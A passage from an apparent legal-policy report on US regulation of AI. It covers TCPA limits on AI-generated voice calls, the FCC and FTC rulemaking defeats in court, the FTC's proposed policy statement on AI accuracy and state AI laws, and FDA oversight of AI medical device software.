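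A company's best reply is that Congress was concerned with machines that cannot hold a conversation. An automated caller in 1991 could not answer a question or recognize a request to stop calling. A conversational AI agent can do both, so a company might say it is closer to a human employee than to a tape. The clause on home lines gives this argument some support because it refers to delivering a message, which sounds more like making an announcement than holding a conversation. But the clause on cellphones has no such words, and courts usually assume that Congress intended such differences to matter. The word "artificial" also describes the voice, however well the machine can converse. The argument has some chance of succeeding for home lines but very little for cellphones.

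Callers have had more success with another part of the sentence, the requirement that someone "make" a call "using" the voice. In *Moore v. Farmers Group* (October 2025), a man spoke to a live operator, who tried to transfer him, and a recording then played. His claim failed because a person had placed the call. JD Supra's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message...* quotes the judge as saying that making a call means "dialing, placing, or initiating" it. In January 2026 the appeals court in California took a similar approach in *Howard v. Republican National Committee*. It held that a text message counts as a call, but that attaching a video which the recipient must press play to hear does not make it a call using a prerecorded voice, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Ninth Circuit Holds that Texts Are “Calls” Under the TCPA* (2026).

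These decisions suggest that a company could get around the ruling by having a person dial, greet the customer and then hand over to an AI agent. A judge who followed *Moore* might find that the company had not made the call using an artificial voice, although one who suspected a trick might disagree. Software that changes a worker's accent during a call raises another problem, because the FCC's reason for calling AI voices artificial is that no person is speaking. The ruling is stronger where an AI system places the call and talks from the start.

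### McLaughlin v. McKesson

Until June 2025, most callers could not have made these arguments against the FCC in an ordinary lawsuit. Under the Hobbs Act, direct challenges to FCC orders must be filed in a federal court of appeals within 60 days. Seven appeals courts had concluded that trial judges therefore had to accept the FCC's readings of the 1991 act, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2025). For the AI-voice ruling, the 60 days ended in April 2024, before most companies that now sell AI phone agents had any reason to challenge it.

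The case that changed this concerned faxes, which the same act regulates. McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates sued the drug distributor McKesson on behalf of a large group of recipients of unsolicited fax advertisements. The FCC then ruled that the act did not cover faxes people received through online services. The lower courts treated that ruling as binding, and the group claim failed. On 20 June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed, six to three. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that a trial judge must interpret the statute independently while giving the agency's reading "appropriate respect" (SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation* (2025)). Justice Kagan, dissenting, thought that a party who had passed up the chance to challenge an agency's order in time should not be able to attack it later.

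Several trial judges have since used this freedom to reject FCC readings. The act lets people on the national Do Not Call list sue over a "telephone call", and the FCC counts text messages as calls. The *TCPA Tracker* (2026) and Hogan Lovells' *District courts increasingly divided on whether the TCPA allows Do-Not-Call claims* (2026) report that judges in Florida and Georgia disagreed, though other judges still side with the commission. The *Tracker* also covers a Maryland decision of March 2026 that departed from the FCC's reading on written consent. That could weaken one part of the AI-voice ruling, because the written-consent requirement for sales calls comes from the FCC's rules, while the act requires only "prior express consent".

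Since *McLaughlin*, no court appears to have decided whether an AI-generated voice is artificial. The text-message cases are a poor guide because it is much easier to describe a synthetic voice as artificial than to describe a text as a telephone call.

### The consent rule that went too far

In January 2025 the FCC lost a case under the same act over a rule that would have changed what consent means. Companies that sell customer leads often run websites where a person who wants, say, an insurance quote ticks one box and agrees to calls from many firms. The commission's December 2023 rule limited each consent to one seller and to calls "logically and topically" related to the website where the person gave it.

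An industry group, the Insurance Marketing Coalition, challenged the rule in the Eleventh Circuit, the court that had ruled against the FTC in *LabMD*. On 24 January 2025, one business day before the rule was due to take effect, the court vacated it. Morrison Foerster's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FCC's TCPA One-to-One Consent Rule* (2025) quotes the court's finding that the commission had exceeded its authority by trying to "redefine" prior express consent. In the ordinary sense of the word, a person can knowingly consent to calls from twenty insurers by ticking one box. The act did not let the FCC add conditions to consent, even if the FCC was right that many people do not realize what they are agreeing to.

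Debevoise's *The Eleventh Circuit Invalidates TCPA Rules* (2025) stresses that the court struck down the rule even though Congress had expressly empowered the FCC to make rules under the act. The rule had also gone through public comment, a longer process than the one behind the AI-voice ruling. The two differ in how they treat the statute's wording, since the AI-voice ruling applied the word "artificial" to a new technology that fits it, while the invalidated rule narrowed the word "consent".

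The distinction could affect the FCC's next steps on AI. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), a proposal the commission published that September, suggested defining an "AI-generated call" and requiring callers to disclose their use of AI. Callers would have to mention AI when they ask for consent, and a challenger would say that this again adds a condition to consent. They would also have to disclose it at the start of the call. This second requirement looks safer because the act already directs the FCC to make automated messages identify the caller.

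### If the FCC changes its mind

The FCC under Carr has been less eager to restrict automated calls. The commission postponed the consent rule for a year before the Eleventh Circuit vacated it later the same day. In January 2026 it again delayed the part of another consent rule that would make one request to stop end all of a company's automated calls and texts (Kelley Drye's *Important Robocall Regulatory Updates* (2026)).

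In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative political group, asked the FCC to let callers use artificial voices, including AI-generated ones, in political calls to cellphones without consent. Its president, David McIntosh, argued that campaign messages deserve the same treatment as routine notices about deliveries and bank accounts. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation" (ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026)). The FCC took public comments until 19 October, but a spokesperson said the agency had no plans to move towards an order (EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026)).

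If the commission went further and withdrew the 2024 ruling, the act would still contain the words "artificial or prerecorded voice" and the right to claim $500. A person who got an AI call could sue, and the judge would decide what "artificial" means. *McLaughlin* helps the consumer because the judge would not have to accept the FCC's new view, and a sudden reversal would earn little respect under *Skidmore*. The FTC could end Rytr's ban with two votes because the ban existed only in its order, but the FCC cannot repeal the ban on AI voices if it read the statute correctly in 2024, because that ban would come from the statute itself.

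However, Congress let the FCC exempt calls to cellphones that are "not charged to the called party", on whatever conditions the FCC thinks necessary to protect privacy. Club for Growth needs such an exemption because waiving the FCC's own rule would leave the statutory ban in place. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) treats the petition as a request for both a waiver and an exemption.

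An exemption would be harder to challenge than a new definition of "artificial", since Congress expressly left exemptions to the commission. Opponents could still argue that the calls use up some people's prepaid minutes, or that the FCC had ignored privacy. They could also cite *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), in which political consultants challenged the ban on automated calls to cellphones as a restriction on speech. The Supreme Court left the ban in place but struck down its exception for calls collecting government debts, because the exception favoured one kind of speech. An exemption for political calls alone would be open to the same objection. Campaigns could rely on the exemption until a court struck it down, and voters who received the calls would have difficulty collecting damages.

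## FTC rules and policy statements on AI

The FTC has no general rule on AI and has pursued AI companies one at a time. A rule would bind the whole industry, make refunds easier to recover and allow fines for a first offence. But courts have cancelled four of the FTC's recent rules, and its current leaders don't want to write one for AI. Chris Mufarrige, head of its consumer protection bureau, told a conference in January 2026 that "there's no appetite for anything AI-related" among its planned rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids' Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026). In July 2026 the commission instead proposed a policy statement on AI, which is a weaker instrument.

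### The procedure for consumer-protection rules

In 1973 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld an FTC rule that made petrol stations post octane ratings, accepting that the commission could write binding rules. Two years later Congress confirmed that power for unfair or deceptive practices, but required a much slower procedure than other agencies have to follow. In 1978 the commission proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children. *The Washington Post* objected that this would make it "a great national nanny", as Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts, and in 1980 Congress added more steps to the procedure.

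Under Section 18 of the FTC Act, a rule now goes through roughly these stages:

1. The commission publishes an advance notice that describes the problem and possible responses, invites comments, and sends the notice to committees in both houses of Congress.
2. It establishes that it has reason to believe the practice is "prevalent", because it has already issued orders against it or has other evidence of a widespread pattern.
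3. It publishes the proposed text. If the rule would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, it also publishes a preliminary analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives.
4. It takes written comments and offers a hearing, where people may cross-examine witnesses on important disputed facts.
5. It publishes the final rule and explains how common the practice is, why it is unfair or deceptive, and what the rule will cost.
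6. Opponents have 60 days to petition a federal appeals court, which cancels the rule if substantial evidence in the record does not support it.

The rule must also define the forbidden practices "with specificity". In 1979 the federal appeals court in New York set aside a rule on vocational schools partly because the commission had prescribed refund terms without properly defining the practices those terms were meant to prevent.

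Some AI rules would meet these conditions much more easily than others. The commission could probably write a rule against advertising an AI product's accuracy without tests to support the figure. It has already acted against several companies over such claims, so it could show that the practice is prevalent, and it could define the practice in a sentence. A rule requiring developers to test powerful models for dangerous abilities would be much harder to justify, because the worst harms it would address might not have happened yet, and the commission can hardly show that a harm is prevalent before it occurs.

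The commission came closest to a general rule in August 2022, when it published an advance notice on "commercial surveillance." It asked 95 questions, including several on errors and discrimination by algorithms, but never followed the notice with a proposed rule.

### The disputed power to make competition rules

Section 5 also forbids unfair methods of competition, and the 1975 procedure does not cover rules on those methods. The FTC has argued that it can make such rules under Section 6(g), which lets it "make rules and regulations" to carry out the FTC Act, through the ordinary process of publishing a proposal, taking comments and giving reasons. If so, it might try to use a rule to reach developers that skip safety tests, arguing that they gain an unfair advantage over rivals that pay for testing.

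In April 2024 the commission used Section 6(g) to ban nearly all non-compete clauses, which stop people from leaving an employer to join or start a rival. It estimated that they bound 30 million workers. The tax firm Ryan sued, and on 20 August 2024 Judge Ada Brown of the federal court in Dallas set the ban aside nationwide, two weeks before it was to take effect. She held in *Ryan LLC v. FTC* that Section 6(g) lets the commission make rules only about its own organization and procedures. She took the lack of any penalty for breaking such rules as a sign that Congress never meant them to bind companies. She also found that the commission had not justified such a broad ban.

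The FTC had two good replies. The court in the 1973 octane case had held that Section 6(g) gave the commission power to make binding rules. And when Congress created the slower procedure in 1975, it specified that the new limits did not affect "any authority" the commission had to make competition rules. Brown answered that a clause preserving whatever authority exists does not create any. A month earlier, a federal judge in Philadelphia had thought the FTC would probably win this argument. A judge in Florida had blocked the ban for one company under the major questions doctrine, but had not ruled out all competition rules under Section 6(g).

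Appeals courts might have settled the disagreement, but on 5 September 2025 the commission voted 3–1 to drop its appeals. Its chairman by then was Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the noncompete ban in 2024 because he thought the FTC lacked the power to impose it. A future commission could try again, since Brown's decision does not bind other judges. It would have to defend its reading of the same short statutory provision without *Chevron* deference, and a company challenging the rule could quote Ferguson's view. An AI safety rule would also raise a stronger major questions objection than the octane labeling rule did.

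### How the other rules failed

| Rule | Court and date | Ground | Kind of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on non-compete clauses | Federal district court in Dallas, August 2024 | Section 6(g) gives no power to make binding competition rules | Authority |
| Car sales | Fifth Circuit, January 2025 | The FTC published no advance notice | Procedure |
| "Click to cancel" for subscriptions | Eighth Circuit, July 2025 | The FTC published no preliminary analysis of costs and benefits | Procedure |
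| Merger-filing form | Federal district court in eastern Texas, February 2026 | The FTC did not show that the form's benefits justified its burden | Authority and reasoning |

The car rule would have stopped dealers from advertising false prices and from charging for extras without the buyer's clear consent. Congress had exempted such rules from the slow procedure in 2010, so the FTC proposed the rule without first issuing an advance notice. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, vacated the rule by two votes to one because the FTC's own regulations still required that notice.

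The subscription rule would have required companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up. The FTC initially estimated the rule's effect at under $100 million a year, so it skipped the preliminary analysis. But it estimated that 106,000 companies sold such subscriptions, which meant the rule would pass the threshold if it cost each of them about $940. The official who presided over the hearing concluded that the rule would pass it. The commission published a full analysis with the final rule, but the Eighth Circuit held that this came too late for companies to dispute the figures or propose something cheaper. The court vacated the rule six days before companies had to comply with its main provisions.

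The merger case is harder to classify. Congress lets the FTC require whatever information is "necessary and appropriate" for reviewing large mergers before they close, so its power to issue a form was not in doubt. The new form added an average of 68 hours of work to each filing, by the FTC's estimate. The judge struck down the form, finding that the commission had not shown enough benefit to make that burden "necessary and appropriate" and that its reasoning was inadequate. All five commissioners, from both parties, had voted for the form in 2024.

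An agency that loses in court on procedure can start again and complete the step it missed, but it can't do that if the court rules that it lacks authority. The Fifth and Eighth Circuits ruled against the FTC on procedure, and neither held that it lacks authority to regulate car sales or subscriptions. Almost any general AI rule would cost companies more than $100 million a year, so under the subscription ruling the commission would have to publish its estimates at the outset and give companies time to challenge them.

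### The rules still in force

Several recent FTC rules have survived. One, in force since April 2024, forbids impersonating businesses and government agencies. Another, adopted in December 2024, covers hidden fees for event tickets and short-term lodging. The commission had originally proposed to regulate such fees across nearly the whole economy. The commission still makes rules of this kind. The law firm newsletter *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (December 16, 2025)* reports an announcement that FTC staff would begin work on fees in rental housing.

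The FTC's rule on fake reviews forbids writing, buying or selling them, including those written by AI, whereas the Rytr order banned a tool that somebody might use to write them. The commission took 21 months to make the rule and adopted it unanimously in August 2024. Ferguson voted for it a month before he dissented from the case against Rytr. On 22 December 2025, the day the commission cancelled the Rytr order, it also sent letters to ten companies warning them about possible breaches of the rule, according to *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (January 6, 2026)*.

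In 2024 the FTC proposed extending the impersonation rule to private individuals. The proposal would also have covered AI tools more directly, by holding companies liable if they supplied a tool knowing, or having reason to know, that a customer would use it to impersonate someone. It had gone no further by the time Mufarrige spoke in January 2026.

The commission's rules on children's privacy also affect AI training. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 directed the FTC to write these rules through the ordinary rulemaking process. Under amendments the commission made in 2025, a company needs separate parental consent before it discloses a child's data to others for purposes that are not integral to its service. The FTC explained that training AI is not integral. Under that reading, a children's app needs separate consent before it sells data to an AI developer for training.

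### Corner Post and the time limit for suing

*Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024) gave challengers more time to sue over many older rules. A North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 wanted to challenge a 2011 Federal Reserve rule on debit-card fees. The general deadline for suing the government is six years, and the lower courts counted from 2011. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the six years begin when the rule first injures the person who sues, so a new business can challenge a rule of any age.

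The decision does not affect every FTC rule in the same way. A challenge to a consumer-protection rule under Section 18 must come within 60 days after the FTC issues the rule, and the Court did not change deadlines of that type. A company that misses the deadline may still be able to contest the rule if the FTC later enforces it, since the FTC Act treats enforcement cases separately. But it can't sue before then to have the rule canceled for everyone.

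Competition rules under Section 6(g) and the children's privacy rules have no two-month deadline for challenges, so a start-up founded in 2035 could challenge an AI rule made under either power in 2028. The slow procedure therefore has an advantage for the commission, because a rule made that way is much less exposed to later attack once it survives its first two months.

### The December 2025 order on state AI laws

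On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considers too burdensome. An executive order instructs federal officials and cannot cancel a state law by itself. According to Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, the order told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws. It also told agencies to look for grants they could withhold from states with those laws, the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard that would replace the states' own, and White House advisers to draft legislation.

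Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, thinks the threat to grants has the most potential to change what states do. More than $21 billion in broadband money may be at stake, and the prospect of losing it for years could discourage a legislature even if the state would eventually win in court. He is sceptical of the lawsuits and more sceptical of the FCC standard, because the commission regulates telecommunications and has never had significant power over AI development.

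The order also directed the FTC to explain when its deception law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. It singled out a 2024 Colorado law that required companies to use reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in how AI systems treat people or in the results they produce. When the FTC acted, Colorado had already repealed that law and replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027 (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

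### Why the FTC thinks correcting bias can be deceptive

The FTC voted 2–0 to publish its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 1 July and took comments until the end of the month. It appears not to have adopted a final version by early December.

Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC bases its argument on advertising. In the FTC's view, AI companies have promised "explicitly and implicitly" that their systems will do what users ask as faithfully as the technology allows. Users therefore have no reason to expect a developer to steer answers towards a hidden goal, so a developer that does this may be deceiving them. The commission's example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what the developer sees as "historical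 injustices". Ordinary errors, including false statements that models invent, don't count as deception unless the company misleads people about how often they happen.

A company can avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but the disclosure must be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect. A line in the terms of service is not enough. Showing that it was trying to comply with state law will not help the company either.

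Part of the FTC's statement on AI bias restates existing law. Sayyed (2026), in a comment to the commission, agrees that AI products have no exemption from Section 5 and that the FTC has long applied it to new technology. If a company advertises that its hiring software ranks applicants purely by predicted performance, but secretly adjusts the rankings for another reason, it has made a false claim about its product, and the FTC can sue without a policy statement. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* finds little more than this in the statement's legal analysis, which covers companies' claims about their models but not the models' output.

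Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital rights groups, dispute the FTC's inference that selling a general chatbot implies a promise of neutrality. They point out that the FTC cites no survey of what users believe. The FTC's footnotes quote xAI marketing its Grok chatbot as "truth-seeking" and Anthropic marketing Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". These are different promises, and people can choose between them. The groups also argue that there is no neutral version of a chatbot for the developer to distort. A model is barely usable after its initial training on text, and developers make it useful by choosing which answers to reward.

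*Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, from the NCLC, a legal centre for low-income consumers, disputes the assumption that reducing bias reduces accuracy. The objection is strong for hiring software. Suppose a model learned from a firm's past hiring decisions, in which managers had often rejected well-qualified women. Its unadjusted ranking would predict the managers' decisions, which are a poor guide to who would do the job well, so an adjustment could make it more accurate. The FTC's theory works best where a question has a checkable answer and the developer knowingly trains the model to answer it incorrectly.

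### The First Amendment objections

The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, and the FTC would rely on that in court. Its critics reply that the commission is actually judging the content of AI models' answers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to show as protected expression, and said that the government may not try to correct the balance of private speech. Public Knowledge and its co-authors argue that a developer's choices about a model deserve the same protection.

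Courts have not settled whether chatbot output is speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of the case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that Character.AI's output is speech. If other judges agree, the critics' argument will be much weaker.

The three groups have a better argument in the FTC's choice of examples. The commission warns about developers who pursue "so-called 'equity'", and its statement follows an earlier order on AI bought by federal agencies, which lists disfavoured ideas such as critical race theory. The three groups say that the FTC never investigated xAI, although Grok at one point repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. If the commission acted only against developers whose hidden aims were of one political kind, a court could find viewpoint discrimination, which the First Amendment almost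 never allows.

The disclosure option could also be vulnerable. The government can generally require companies to publish "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. It has much less freedom to make a company announce that it has put ideology ahead of accuracy, particularly if the company disagrees. CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias* reports that objections of these kinds have come from both left and right. The FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a national security think tank, is more sympathetic to the premise and treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer-protection issue.

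### What a policy statement can do to state law

In a policy statement, an agency tells the public how it reads the law and plans to use its discretion. The statement creates no duties, so the FTC can't fine a company for ignoring it. In any lawsuit, the FTC would still have to prove that the company made a misleading claim that mattered to a reasonable consumer. When the FCC tried to enforce its 2005 policy statement on internet access against Comcast, the federal appeals court in Washington threw out the order in 2010 because no statute supported it.

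In the proposed statement, the FTC accepts that the FTC Act does not expressly override state law, but argues that a state law is invalid where it conflicts with Section 5, as a law requiring AI companies to deceive people would. The statement also allows companies to cure the deception by telling users what they are doing. This removes most of the conflict on which the FTC's argument depends, because a company could adjust its model to satisfy Colorado, disclose the adjustment and comply with both Colorado law and Section 5, unless the state prohibited the disclosure.

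Arnold & Porter suggests that, as a fallback, the commission could argue that laws like Colorado's are an obstacle to the purpose of Section 5 because they push developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. A judge could accept this argument in principle, but it needs evidence of what the law makes developers do. The new Colorado law mainly requires documentation and notices to consumers. In discrimination cases under existing state law, it also limits a developer's liability to uses that the developer intended or marketed.

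Courts would not owe the FTC's view much respect either. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the FDA's claim that its approval of drug labels displaced state lawsuits, partly because the agency had reversed its earlier position. The FTC has a similar problem. Bullock notes that under Lina Khan it published guidance warning that selling racially biased algorithms could break Section 5. As far as he can tell, it has never used the deception ban to override a state civil rights or consumer law. He expects states to win if the matter reaches court. A company sued under a state law could still cite the statement in its defence, and some companies may change their models to avoid an FTC investigation.

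Policy statements can still last if they persuade people. The FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness supplied most of the definition that Congress wrote into the FTC Act in 1994, and courts still use its 1983 statement on deception. Both summarized decades of cases. By contrast, the commission withdrew its 2015 statement on unfair competition in 2021, after control passed to the other party. The accuracy statement is more like the 2015 statement. If the two commissioners adopt it, a later majority could quickly withdraw it.

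### The AI rule most likely to last

The commission's best chance is a narrow Section 18 rule against particular false claims about AI products, such as invented accuracy figures. Congress plainly granted the power to make such a rule, and the commission's past cases would help show that the practice is prevalent. The company in the earlier example that lied about its tool and took in $10 million would then face refunds, and possibly fines, in a single lawsuit. A rule could also require companies to publish some facts. Public Knowledge and its co-authors suggest that the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives its chatbot, could be one, because disclosing it would not require a company to characterize its own beliefs. The FTC would first have to show that keeping the prompt secret misleads people in a way that matters to them.

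Time is the main obstacle to an FTC rule on AI. If the commission began in January 2027 and worked as fast as it did on its fake reviews rule, it would finish in October 2028. Under the Congressional Review Act, a new Congress could cancel the rule in early 2029 by simple majorities, with the new president's signature. If the rule survived, a later commission that opposed it would have to repeat the whole Section 18 procedure to repeal it.

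Neither Section 18 nor Section 6(g) of the FTC Act looks adequate for a rule on how developers build and test their most powerful models. Section 18 requires a specific and prevalent unfair or deceptive practice, and Section 6(g) may not authorize binding rules at all. A statute like the one behind the FTC's children's privacy rules would help, because in it Congress named the subject and told the commission to regulate it.

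## The FDA's control of AI medical software

Congress has given the FDA the kind of power over medical products that the FTC lacks over AI developers. The FDA can keep many medical devices off the market until it has reviewed them, and it can order recalls of dangerous ones. Congress also amended the device law in 2016 and 2022 to deal with software and with products that change after review. These powers apply only to products that count as "devices", and in 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down an FDA rule for interpreting that word too broadly.

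### How software becomes a medical device

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an "instrument, apparatus, implement, machine, contrivance" or "other similar or related article" that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the body in some way other than as a drug. The maker's intention matters more than the technology. A program that measures dark spots in photographs is a device if a company sells it for finding skin cancer, but not if the company sells it for inspecting paint. The FDA infers the intention mainly from labels, advertising and other statements by the company.

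The amount of review depends on the device's risk. For a moderate-risk device, the maker usually files a 510(k) notification to show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate. A new type of device without a predicate can go through the De Novo process. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

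IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways* counts 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices on 5 September 2026, of which 1,553 came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. The FDA cautions that the list is incomplete. The list had 1,451 entries a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that none of the devices uses generative AI.

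### Recalls

If the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, it must order the company to stop distributing it and tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it. The company can get a hearing within ten days, and the FDA can then expand the order into a recall. The FDA rarely needs to do this, because companies usually recall faulty devices themselves. Researchers reported in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that 60 of the 950 AI devices they examined had been recalled a total of 182 times.

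A software recall can mean issuing a corrected version or returning to the previous one, without destroying anything. Lee wanted a similar range of remedies for the FTC's model deletion orders. The act also lets the FDA order a company to repair or replace some defective devices or refund their price, whereas Section 13(b) gives the FTC no express power to order refunds.

### The software that Congress excluded

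The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including hospital administration programs and apps that encourage a healthy lifestyle without dealing with disease. The most disputed exclusion covers clinical decision support, meaning software that helps health professionals decide what to do for a patient. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its current guidance, lists the four conditions such software must meet:

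1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

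The guidance applies these conditions to dozens of products, including the following.

| Software | How the FDA treats it |
| --- | --- |
| Lists treatment options for kidney failure from published guidelines and shows the doctor how the patient fits them | Not a device |
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements |
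| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | A device |
| Detects sepsis from a patient's records and alerts staff | A device |
| Finds and highlights abnormalities in a scan | A device |
| Calculates an insulin dose for a diabetic patient to take | A device |

The third and fourth conditions leave the most room for dispute. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment failed the third condition because the FDA considered it to be directing the doctor. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the FDA had added conditions that were not in the statute. In January 2026 the FDA kept its interpretation but said it would not enforce it where only one option is clinically appropriate.

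The FDA's rule about urgent decisions has a similar weakness, because the statute does not mention time. The agency reasons that a doctor who has minutes to act cannot review the basis for a recommendation and will tend to trust the software. A judge who interpreted the statute without deferring to the FDA might well accept this reasoning for a stroke alert, but doubt the agency's position that a single recommendation does not count as a recommendation.

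The FDA still considers software a device when it chooses not to enforce device law against it, so a later commissioner could start enforcing that law. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA issued the January guidance without seeking public comment, which they consider unusual for changes of this size. The agency could reverse the changes just as quickly. The four conditions are harder to undo because only Congress can change them. The FDA can still bring excluded software back under device law, but only by issuing an order, after notice and comment, finding that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

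### How a model can change after clearance

Normally, a maker that changes a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness must file again. This rule is awkward for AI models, which often improve with retraining. The FDA therefore began accepting predetermined change control plans, in which a maker describes planned changes for the FDA to review in advance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first plans to 2020. A company that had lost business to a device with such a plan could have argued that the FDA had no power to excuse the maker from filing again. Congress settled the question in December 2022 with the provision now in the U.S. Code as *Predetermined change control plans for devices*.

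FDA guidance, last revised in August 2025, asks an AI company to describe the planned changes, set out how it will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells a program that marks possible tumours on chest scans and wants to retrain it every six months. The plan could work like this:

1. In its original filing, the company says it will retrain the program on scans from more hospitals and more types of scanner, without changing its purpose.
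2. The company fixes the test in advance. A new version must find at least 90 percent of the tumours in a set of scans that the program has never trained on, and wrongly flag at most 10 percent of healthy scans. It must also meet both limits separately for men and women.
3. The FDA reviews the plan along with the program and clears them together.
4. After six months, the retrained version finds 93 percent of tumours and wrongly flags 8 percent of healthy scans. The company releases it, updates the label as the plan requires and files nothing new.
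5. The next version finds 95 percent but wrongly flags 13 percent. It fails the test, so the company keeps the old version in use.

The company would have to file again to make the program look for pneumonia as well, because the plan covers only tumours. The U.S. Code also forbids using a version changed under a plan as a predicate. Otherwise a rival could win clearance by comparing its product with a version the FDA had never examined.

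These plans are harder to use when a company builds its device on someone else's model, because the owner may update the model on its own schedule and the device maker can hardly plan for changes it doesn't control. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, a paper the FDA published in August 2026 suggests retesting a changed device on the original benchmarks, possibly under a change plan, and raises updates by outside suppliers as a separate question.

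### The laboratory-test ruling

A laboratory-developed test is one that a laboratory designs and carries out itself, such as a genetic test for an inherited cancer risk. The FDA had maintained since 1992 that these tests were medical devices but had generally not enforced device law against them. Its rule of 6 May 2024 would have phased out that exception over four years. The American Clinical Laboratory Association and the Association for Molecular Pathology sued. On 31 March 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of the federal court in eastern Texas vacated the rule in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. FDA*.

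Jordan read the statute's list of instruments, machines and other articles as describing physical products. He considered a laboratory test a professional service, in which trained people apply a procedure to a sample and report what they find. They may use chemicals and analysers that are devices, but that doesn't make the procedure a device. Congress had also regulated laboratories separately, in a 1988 statute that a different agency administers.

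The FDA had claimed authority over laboratory-developed tests (LDTs) for three decades, but the court still struck down its rule. *Loper Bright* required Judge Jordan to decide for himself what "device" meant, and an agency that has rarely acted on its reading of a statute has a weak claim to a court's respect for that reading. Arnold & Porter's *LDTs Are Not Devices Under the FDCA* (2025) counts the decision among the first on an FDA rule since *Loper Bright*.

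He also stressed how much authority the FDA was claiming. The agency estimated that the rule would affect about 80,000 existing tests at nearly 1,200 laboratories and cost the laboratories more than $1 billion a year. Bills that would have given the FDA express authority over the tests had failed in Congress.

The FDA did not appeal, and in September 2025 it restored the old text of its regulation. Jordan's decision does not bind other judges, but no appeals court has overturned it, so anyone who disputes the FDA's authority over a new kind of product can cite it.

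### An image-reading tool

The 2016 amendment implies that software can be a device even though it isn't a physical object, so the maker of an AI tool that reads scans couldn't rely on Jordan's reasoning. Congress excluded some software from the definition of a device, which would have been unnecessary if no software could be one. It did not exclude any software that analyses medical images. A judge could therefore conclude that the tool is a device without deferring to the FDA.

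The scale of the industry supports the FDA here. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), radiology makes up 76 percent of the agency's list, or more than 1,200 devices, and in the 1990s the FDA was reviewing software for finding tumours in mammograms. The agency would be continuing its ordinary work, so a major questions challenge is very unlikely to succeed.

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA tells makers of AI devices what to put in their filings, including how they trained the model and how well it works for different groups of patients. Under its January 2026 guidance, device law still covers image analysis, including analysis of images that were not taken for a medical purpose. For example, a holiday photo counts as a medical image when software checks it for signs of skin cancer.

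A hospital that trains its own image-reading software and uses it only on its own patients has a better case against the FDA, because it resembles a laboratory with its own test. The hospital could argue that its radiologists are providing a service, not selling a product. The FDA would answer that the 2016 amendment refers to software functions, regardless of who wrote them.

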